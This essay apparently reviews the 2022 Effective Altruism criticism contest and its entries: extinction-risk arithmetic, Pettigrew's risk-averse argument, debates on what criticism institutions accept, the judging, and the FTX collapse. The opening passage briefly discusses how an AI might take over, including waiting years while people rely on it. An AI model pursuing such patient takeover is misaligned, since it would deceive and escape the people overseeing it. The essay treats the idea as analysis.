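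Nobody has tested that trade-off between intelligence and experiment at the level of intelligence in question. AI has sped up work most clearly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, while Fodor's examples all involve laboratories and factories. But long delays are reassuring only if people notice what is happening and can still intervene. An AI that companies and governments already relied on could wait fifteen years. Fodor's criticisms are therefore strongest against sudden takeovers that begin from a position of weakness.

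Grace (2022) published *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* on August 31, the day before the contest closed. The essay looks for gaps at an earlier stage of the argument. Its outline of the standard case begins with the claim that any given superhuman AI system is likely to be "goal-directed", partly because goal-directed systems would be commercially useful and training might produce goals nobody intended. If that claim is false, there may be no AI trying to take over, in which case Fodor's practical questions don't arise.

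### What reducing the risk is worth

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, granted that the danger might be high. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), Thorstad used a short mathematical argument to show that a high risk can make reducing it less valuable.

Suppose that every century of human existence has the same value, *v*, and that each carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. If humanity gets through the present century, it can expect to complete 1 ÷ *r* centuries in all, counting this one. Surviving this century is therefore worth *v* ÷ *r*. Now suppose that somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*. The chance of survival rises by *f* × *r*, so the gain is

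*f* × *r* × (*v* ÷ *r*) = *f* × *v*

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given percentage doesn't depend on how high the risk is. If the risk is higher, the cut removes more danger but saves less of a future, because later centuries are just as dangerous. The table shows the calculation for a 10% cut, first assuming that all centuries are equally good and then without that assumption.

| | Risk of 2% per century | Risk of 20% per century |
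|---|---|---|
| Value of surviving this century | 50*v* | 5*v* |
| Risk after a 10% cut | 1.8% | 18% |
| Value of the cut | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| Value of the cut if the value of centuries grows linearly | 5*v* | 0.5*v* |
| Value of the cut if it grows with the square of time | 495*v* | 4.5*v* |

A tenth of a century's value is still a lot, but it is far less than the astronomical figures longtermists often use. Growth helps the optimist much more than the pessimist.

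Thorstad concluded that pessimists need a "time of perils", an idea that goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this view, the present is unusually dangerous, but humanity will be very safe if it survives. This only helps the pessimists' case if the period of danger is short and the later risk is extremely low. If the risk is 20% for two centuries and 0.01% after that, the same 10% cut is worth 160*v*. The value falls to about 27*v* if the danger lasts for ten centuries, and to only 1.6*v* if it lasts for two but the later risk is 1%.

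It is hard to see what would make the future that safe. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but the philosopher Toby Ord estimated this century's existential risk at 1 in 10,000 from all natural causes combined and 1 in 6 overall. A colony on Mars might offer little protection from a hostile superintelligence. Richer societies may spend more on safety, but they would have to do so early enough and on the right things. Thorstad set aside the possibility that a superintelligent AI that did not kill everyone would permanently protect humanity from everything else. Many people who worry about AI believe this, so the argument weakens the case for work on pandemics or nuclear war more than the case for work on AI risk.

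The comment that earned the panel's extra $1,000 disputed the assumption that risk stays constant. The commenter argued that 10²⁰ people should be much harder to wipe out than 10¹⁰, especially once they are spread across space, and that richer people will pay more to stay alive. Even a constant risk of 0.01% per century would give humanity practically no chance of lasting ten billion years, which the commenter found absurd. Future centuries might also be worth a billion times as much as this one, just because a civilisation could use far more of the sun's energy.

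Thorstad replied that humanity has a real chance of surviving indefinitely only if the risk keeps falling, and falls fast, and asked what would cause that. The question is fair, but the comment shows how much depends on *v*. If later centuries are a billion times more valuable, even a small chance of reaching them outweighs everything in the table. Thorstad can still demand that longtermists defend their optimism about the distant future explicitly, instead of just pointing to a high risk today.

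### Whether the case needs future people

By 2022 some people in EA wanted to avoid this debate. They argued that if AI might kill everyone alive within decades, nobody has to care about future generations to see the problem. The forecaster Eli Lifland tested this argument in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022) by estimating the cost of different ways to save one present life, or the equivalent.

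| Way of helping | Cost per present life saved |
|---|---|
| Reducing AI risk | $375 |
| Animal welfare | $450 |
| Reducing existential risk from pandemics | $1,000 |
| Preventing nuclear war | $1,250 |
| GiveWell's global health charities | $4,500 |

The AI figure assumes that the risk is 10% and that spending $100 million a year for 30 years would cut it by 1%. The $3 billion would then save an expected 8 million of the world's 8 billion people, at $375 each. AI comes out cheapest, but Lifland thought such figures could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred, so the result doesn't necessarily refute the title. The 1% estimate came from an old article by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, and it was unclear whether it meant a hundredth of the risk or a percentage point. The second reading would lower the cost to $37.50 per person.

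A commenter who had written for 80,000 Hours argued against prioritizing AI work on the grounds that the first billion dollars buys the easiest improvements, and later donations might achieve 10 to 100 times less. That would put the cost of saving a life through AI work between $3,750 and $37,500, so bed nets could easily save lives for less money. This objection does little to weaken Lifland's modest conclusion that concern for people alive today may justify a lot of work on AI but doesn't show that AI should come before everything else.

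The answer also depends on who is spending the money. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley use the kind of cost-benefit analysis that governments already use to argue that the case for preventing catastrophes doesn't depend on longtermism. A government can decide that a programme is worth its price to its own citizens. Lifland had replied to an earlier version of this argument, saying that EA donors should compare AI with the best opportunities anywhere in the world, which is a much higher bar.

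In *Longtermism, risk, and extinction* (2022), the Bristol philosopher Richard Pettigrew questioned how longtermists handle risk. They usually multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and pick the option with the highest total. But many people would rather have 30 units of something good for certain than a coin toss for 100 or nothing, even though the coin toss averages 50. Pettigrew argued that this preference can be rational, and applied the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, which gives bad outcomes extra weight.

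In Buchak's theory, a person values a gamble by starting from the worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the chance of doing at least that well. If the function squares the probability, a coin toss between 0 and 100 is worth 0.5² × 100 = 25, so a certain 30 is better.

Pettigrew applied the same rule to the long-term future. He supposed that a long happy future is a thousand times less likely than extinction, and a long miserable one a hundred times less likely than that. In a simplified case, these are the only three outcomes, extinction counts as zero, and the happy future is as good as the miserable one is bad. The happy future then has a chance of about 0.1% and the miserable one about 0.001%. Ordinary expected value favours survival by a wide margin. Under the squaring rule, however, the happy future adds 0.001², or one in a million, while the miserable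 one subtracts about twenty in a million. Somebody who accepted this rule and wanted the best future for humanity would therefore prefer extinction. Pettigrew titled the academic version *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022).

Most readers will take this as a reason to reject the theory. One commenter said that ordinary people would think it insane to destroy the world over a tiny chance of a terrible future. Pettigrew replied that expected value has strange results too, such as preferring a 1 in 10¹⁴ improvement in humanity's chance of lasting a billion years to saving a million lives now. He also conceded that the conclusion depends on how likely the miserable future is. In the simplified case, the conclusion reverses if that future is a thousand times less likely. The entry is better read as a warning that preventing extinction and improving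 the future are different goals, and that a person who is very afraid of the worst outcomes should concentrate on improving the future.

Two entries that won no prizes raised broader questions than whether particular estimates were right. In *Seven Questions for Existential Risk Studies*, Lalitha Sundaram and her colleagues examined the assumptions and habits of the research field. A panellist praised its account of how people in EA form their beliefs and called the paper even-handed "almost to a fault", but expected it to be less useful to readers who knew the field. Another entrant argued that longtermist planning is impossible because the calculations it requires belong to a class of problems that computers can't solve efficiently. A judge objected that such classes describe the worst case and often reveal little about the problems people meet in practice.

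### Where the priority has gone since

EA has moved further towards AI since 2022, when a commenter on Lifland's entry pointed out that the movement spent more on global health than on animal welfare and AI risk combined. In 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. In 2026, the grant-maker EA Funds announced that it would close its Long-Term Future Fund and launched a Transformative AI Fund with a full-time team, mainly to support technical safety and governance.

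Other parts of the movement have also taken up AI. Anima International, an animal charity, started a newsletter on aligning AI with animal welfare, and the philanthropic adviser Longview asked for research proposals on digital minds. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income, hired a video maker to cover everything in EA except AI.

The reasons for the priority have changed as well. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* describes a shift over several years towards dangers that might leave everyone alive, such as a small group using AI to take extreme power. Its author links the shift to the speed of AI progress and concerns about American government, but suspects that social influences within the movement also contributed. The author is unsure how far to follow the shift. Lifland's calculations don't cover the danger of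 a small group taking power, because they count only lives saved.

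## Did the contest invite the criticism that mattered?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz entered an essay arguing that the contest would mostly attract the wrong kind of criticism. In his view, people in EA want to hear about mistakes in their tactics, and usually in their strategy, but only from critics who accept EA's framework. The organisers had said they also welcomed foundational criticism, but Mowshowitz thought the wording of their announcement gave entrants the opposite impression.

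He was still glad that the contest existed and that the prizes were large, and he loved the organisers' question about whether an entry had changed a judge's mind. He thought the contest was worthwhile as long as nobody later used it to claim that EA had dealt with its deeper problems.

### A close reading of the rules

Mowshowitz listed 21 assumptions that he thought the contest took for granted. The moral ones include utilitarianism and the ideas that suffering is what makes things bad and that people should not favour themselves or their families. The practical ones include the ideas that good work can be measured, that organisations should distribute money through grant applications, and that EA should seek converts and protect its reputation. He agreed with four, including the importance of existential risk. He strongly disagreed with thirteen and thought EA took the other four too far.

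Mowshowitz mostly didn't say why he disagreed. One reader complained that he had pointed towards useful criticism without making it, so nobody could be persuaded by it. Mowshowitz replied that if he had explained every disagreement, he would never have finished.

Most of Mowshowitz's essay is about the seven virtues the judges would look for. He saw no reason to score entries on anything except whether they changed minds, if that was the aim. He compared two teachers who set an essay on population ethics. One wants a clear, well-defended position and mentions that this will probably take four or five pages. The other takes off marks for the wrong font. He feared that a list of virtues would make the judges act like the second teacher.

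Mowshowitz was especially suspicious of "constructive and action-relevant". Bosses often suppress bad news by telling people not to raise a problem unless they have a solution. Red teaming is supposed to find where a plan will fail, and fixing the plan is a separate job. The organisers had written that it was "fine to just point out where something is going wrong", but that a concrete improvement was "even better". He took this to mean that an author who wanted EA to stop doing something, without proposing a replacement, would lose marks.

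Mowshowitz had a similar complaint about "aware", the request to address existing replies. He thought an author who wants to find the truth should look for all the good objections, including those nobody has made yet. In his view, the organisers were instead encouraging authors to protect themselves from blame.

The judges also appeared to be EA insiders. Mowshowitz accepted that this would have been fine if the only test were whether insiders had changed their minds, since only they can say. But he expected insiders who had to score a list of virtues and think about the movement's reputation to pass over the things they least wanted to hear. He also distrusted large panels, because their decisions tend to average out into consensus.

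Much of this depends on tone. Mowshowitz admitted that the meaning he took from the wording was often not its literal meaning, and he was most confident about how it affected him. A few people reacted as he feared. One reader had thought about entering but decided against it for the reasons he gave. Another had wanted to write a fundamental critique but was unsure it would be welcome, citing Mowshowitz's essay as a reason, so the essay may have put off some of the critics it was meant to defend.

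The panel gave Mowshowitz $1,000, although many of its members rejected his claims about criticism. They liked the list of assumptions as a starting point for discussion, but found the essay long and a bit convoluted, and thought it lacked concrete recommendations that many people in EA would act on. That last complaint applies the standard he had objected to. It is also a little unfair, since he ended with seven recommendations. The judges could have immediately adopted the first, which was to judge entries only by whether they changed minds.

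Michael Nielsen, who won $5,000 for an essay on EA as a whole, described a related problem as "EA judo". An outsider makes a valid criticism, and people in EA reply that the critic has shown them how to do more good, which strengthens the case for EA. The reply is often reasonable, because a movement that corrects its mistakes does get better, but if people in EA answer every successful criticism this way, none can count against EA. The organisers came close to writing this into the rules when they defined an important issue as one that matters for "our ability to do the most good as a movement". Mowshowitz objected to "as a movement", because he cared whether good gets done, not whether EA does it.

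Several panellists later used Nielsen's term. Nielsen also suggested a second panel of people strongly opposed to EA, who might well have chosen different winners.

### Whether sweeping criticism is the harder kind to hear

Scott Alexander argued almost the reverse in *Criticism of Criticism of Criticism* (2022). He thought institutions enjoy sweeping criticism but resist specific criticism. EA already liked being criticised. On the Forum, a typical careful post by a community leader got 25 to 50 upvotes, while a post arguing against basing development aid on randomised trials got 389.

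Alexander's main example comes from psychiatry, his own profession. The American Psychiatric Association's 2019 meeting offered many sessions on racism and on disrupting the status quo. He said that a psychiatrist at the conference would happily agree that the whole field is systemically racist, but might get angry if asked why they prescribe esketamine instead of ordinary ketamine for depression that hasn't responded to other treatment. The question about esketamine implies that this particular doctor is failing patients and should learn about an unfamiliar drug, while the charge of systemic racism doesn't imply that anyone in the room has done anything wrong.

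As an equivalent in EA, Alexander chose Nuño Sempere's contest entry on Open Philanthropy's criminal justice grants. Before reading it, he couldn't have predicted its conclusion. He could name people who would lose status if it was right, and it clearly implied what the funder should do. People responded politely but argued about the mathematics and whether Sempere had been unfair to identifiable individuals. By contrast, Alexander could guess in advance what an essay on EA's excessive individualism would say, and he had no idea what anyone should do about it.

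Alexander did not think this ruled out deeper change. Newton's theory of gravity fell after astronomers noticed that its prediction for Mercury's orbit was off by about forty arcseconds per century, not because people found it inelegant. He expected that if EA needed a new framework, the first sign would be many similarly dull complaints about particular decisions.

In an answer included in a July episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), Mowshowitz said the psychiatrists were putting on a performance. He said their talks could have been given at another profession's conference with the name changed. In his view, someone who seriously questioned psychiatry as a whole would get funny looks, and people would find a way to ignore them.

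The two writers therefore agreed more than their titles suggest. Both thought that vague self-reproach is easy. Alexander's examples show that people tolerate criticism that requires nothing of them, but foundational criticism can require a great deal. Lukas Gloor's prizewinning essay on population ethics disputes a basic assumption in detail, and someone who accepted its argument might stop believing they are obliged to bring about a vast future population.

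The contest doesn't fit Alexander's theory neatly either, because the judges gave Sempere $5,000 and Alex Bates $25,000 for criticising particular organisations. GiveWell also accepted the deworming critique's main point, and Alex Cohen, replying for GiveWell, expected the entry to change some later funding recommendations. That critique also supports Alexander's advice about what to look for, since its argument about how long an income gain lasts had effects measurable in dollars.

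### What the judges found

Gavin Leech, the judge who read 170 entries, found dozens of new points among them, but most entrants repeated old ones, some dating back to 2011. The repetition could mean that EA ignores its critics, that the critics don't read earlier work, or that there are only a few natural objections, which everybody rediscovers. Leech said he and others were launching a public "bug tracker" to find out which explanation was right and to keep valid criticisms from getting lost.

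Leech thought the fairest complaint was that people in EA underestimate how uncertain their choice of causes is. That choice depends on difficult philosophical questions, and few people act as though they know this. Many other suggestions would have made EA more like ordinary charity. Leech saw some merit in them but thought adopting them all would destroy the movement.

Leech also offered an explanation for why the winners might not look fundamental. He thought a really fundamental challenge changes a reader's mind slowly. The reader notices a problem a little more the next time it comes up, and after about three years thinks differently and has forgotten the original essay. His favourite example was an argument 80,000 Hours had with some Marxists in 2012, after which the two sides ended up closer than anyone would have expected. He thought the judges' own weaknesses were a smaller part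 of the explanation.

If he is right, judging entries only by whether they changed minds, as Mowshowitz proposed, would have favoured narrow entries even more than the list of virtues did. A judge who reads an essay in September and has to say by October whether it changed their mind will notice a spreadsheet error but miss a slow change in their outlook. However, the theory is convenient for the judges, because they can explain any failure to recognise a great critique by saying it hasn't had its effect yet.

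Another judge, Tan Zhi Xuan, basically agreed with Mowshowitz. Xuan, a leftist who rejects the idea that only consequences matter morally, held minority views within EA and would have framed the contest differently to attract kinds of criticism that were missing. The best-known online critics had stayed away, perhaps because people who want EA to disappear have little reason to improve it. Xuan also saw a lack of well-informed criticism from socialists and anarchists, and thought that an entry about demographics and power in EA, which won no prize, deserved at least $5,000. That entry examined how GiveWell decides the relative value of different benefits and proposed making such decisions more democratic. Even so, Xuan, who had begun as a sceptic, finished more optimistic about the format.

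One panellist offered a less political explanation for why so few foundational entries won. Entries that questioned EA's basic assumptions seemed to make fewer clear recommendations, possibly because building new foundations and working out their practical consequences are both a lot of work. If so, a rule that favours practical recommendations will disadvantage foundational entries even if nobody intends it to.

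In April 2025 a Forum user called Yarrow, commenting on Vandaele's *How Democratic Is Effective Altruism* (2025), tried to count the winning essays that made foundational criticisms. Yarrow looked for the kind of criticism a sceptical outsider would make, or that might lead a member to think less of EA or consider leaving. Judging by the summaries of the 31 winners, Yarrow found four, by Tyler Alterman, Nielsen, Abraham Rowe and "Helen". Mowshowitz's essay didn't qualify because it criticised the contest rather than EA itself.

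Those four essays won $12,000, a tenth of the prize money. But Yarrow's criterion is how damaging a piece is to EA, not how fundamental its criticism is. Gloor and Richard Pettigrew also challenge basic assumptions, and including their essays brings the total to six essays and $33,000, more than a quarter of the prize money. Neither count shows whether the judging was biased, because nobody has published a similar count for the entries that lost.

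### The funder as a test case

On August 31, 2022, the day before the deadline, an author using the name Sven Rone published *The Effective Altruism movement is not above conflicts of interest*, a contest entry about Sam Bankman-Fried, whose business was paying for the prizes. Rone argued that Bankman-Fried's donations gave people in EA a reason to protect his reputation and to go easy on cryptocurrency. Rone thought some would dismiss criticism of him and others would keep quiet without quite noticing it.

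Rone's main example was 80,000 Hours, which had benefited from Bankman-Fried's donations and published very favourable coverage of him. 80,000 Hours mentioned the donations at length as something to admire, and Rone had never seen anyone in EA describe them as a possible conflict of interest. Rone called on the movement to disclose such conflicts and develop safeguards against them, arguing that open debate and invitations to criticise were not enough. Rone also warned that a legal or ethical scandal involving Bankman-Fried would inevitably damage EA.

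Rone won no prize, but one judge listed the essay among the entries worth highlighting. The judge said it pointed to an important risk in relying on a few donors, but did not agree with all of its claims. Someone later alleged that the panel had withheld a prize to avoid bad publicity, but offered no evidence. The conflict of interest was still real, and the contest had no rule for entries that criticised its funder.

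Commenting on the results, a reader said it would have been interesting if someone had asked why EA showed so little curiosity about the source of Bankman-Fried's wealth. The reader wondered whether any of it came from fees on scams and money laundering in the crypto markets, but allowed that there might be a perfectly good explanation. Another reader replied with a link to Rone's essay. The first reader followed up with a harsher comment, deleted it after some people downvoted it, and later said they had done so partly out of cowardice.

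FTX, Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in November. It had taken its customers' money, and Bankman-Fried later went to prison. On November 11, less than six weeks after the results, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) announced in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* that they could no longer process grants and that the fund would probably fail to honour many of the grants it had already promised. Will MacAskill was one of the five who signed. In June, the organisers had quoted his worry about people conforming to get funding.

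Neither warning predicted this fraud. Rone's argument would have been just as strong if FTX had been run honestly, because people have a reason to flatter an honest donor too. The reader who commented under the results came closer by asking where the money came from, but suspected that FTX was profiting from other people's crimes. Another reader, who went looking for Rone's essay after the collapse, commented on *The Effective Altruism movement is not above conflicts of interest* that it "didn't forecast FTX fraud", but that events had made it more important.

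People disagreed about how thoroughly a charity should investigate its donors. One commenter argued that nobody can investigate the moral character of everyone they deal with, and that venture capital firms had investigated FTX and still invested. Another answered that the duty depends on the relationship, and that an organisation with four big donors should know more about each of them than a shop knows about its customers. The second argument is stronger here, because Bankman-Fried was a major donor and EA organisations had held him up as a model.

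Some people in EA already knew more than Rone did. Kerry Vaughan wrote in a comment on the resignation statement that a group of staff had left Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, during its first year. Vaughan said they had complained that the firm took reckless risks and failed to keep investors' money separate from its own, and that the basic story had circulated among EA leaders. An anonymous former employee disputed parts of this account, especially the claim that Bankman-Fried had cheated colleagues out of their shares. Another former employee, who posts as nbouscal, thought that claim was overstated but not fundamentally wrong, and remembered Bankman-Fried as someone who believed that rules did not apply to him.

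Vaughan had kept quiet for fear of making powerful enemies. A writing contest was unlikely to bring out this kind of information, because the people who had it were accusing a specific person and the organisers had cautioned entrants against questioning individuals' motives. There were good reasons for that caution, but it meant EA needed another way for former colleagues to report what they had seen. A commenter on *I'm less approving of the EA community now*, a post about the collapse, thought the movement still tolerated abstract criticism much more readily than concrete criticism, and expected a hostile response to anyone who accused a named person of a conflict of interest.

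Mowshowitz later doubted that his essay had lasting value, and a reader replied that FTX had vindicated it. The vindication is partial. Rone's essay criticised EA from within its own framework, holding the movement to its standards of reason and evidence. Its specific target and obvious losers make it closer to what Alexander said institutions resist. But Mowshowitz was right about the effect of an insider panel. Rone admitted having had an incentive not to antagonise the jury and having tried to resist it.

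### After the collapse

It is unclear whether all the winners had received their prizes before FTX failed, or whether any of them gave the money back. The organisers had planned to contact them by October 8. *Prizes for EA red teaming*, a short question on the Forum, suggests that the contest was shut down because FTX paid for it. The 2022 round had already finished, so it can't have been shut down, but the loss of the funder may explain why nobody quickly repeated it.

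The Future Fund had also offered prizes for arguments that would change its views on AI, but the collapse ended the prizes. Open Philanthropy ran its own contest on AI in 2023. Both funders asked people to dispute their estimates, much as Jennifer Lin had disputed Cotra's. A 2026 competition took up cluelessness, the worry that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of an action well enough to know whether it does more good than the alternatives. This challenge is more fundamental, because a movement that tries to find the best ways of helping has to assume that people can compare them.
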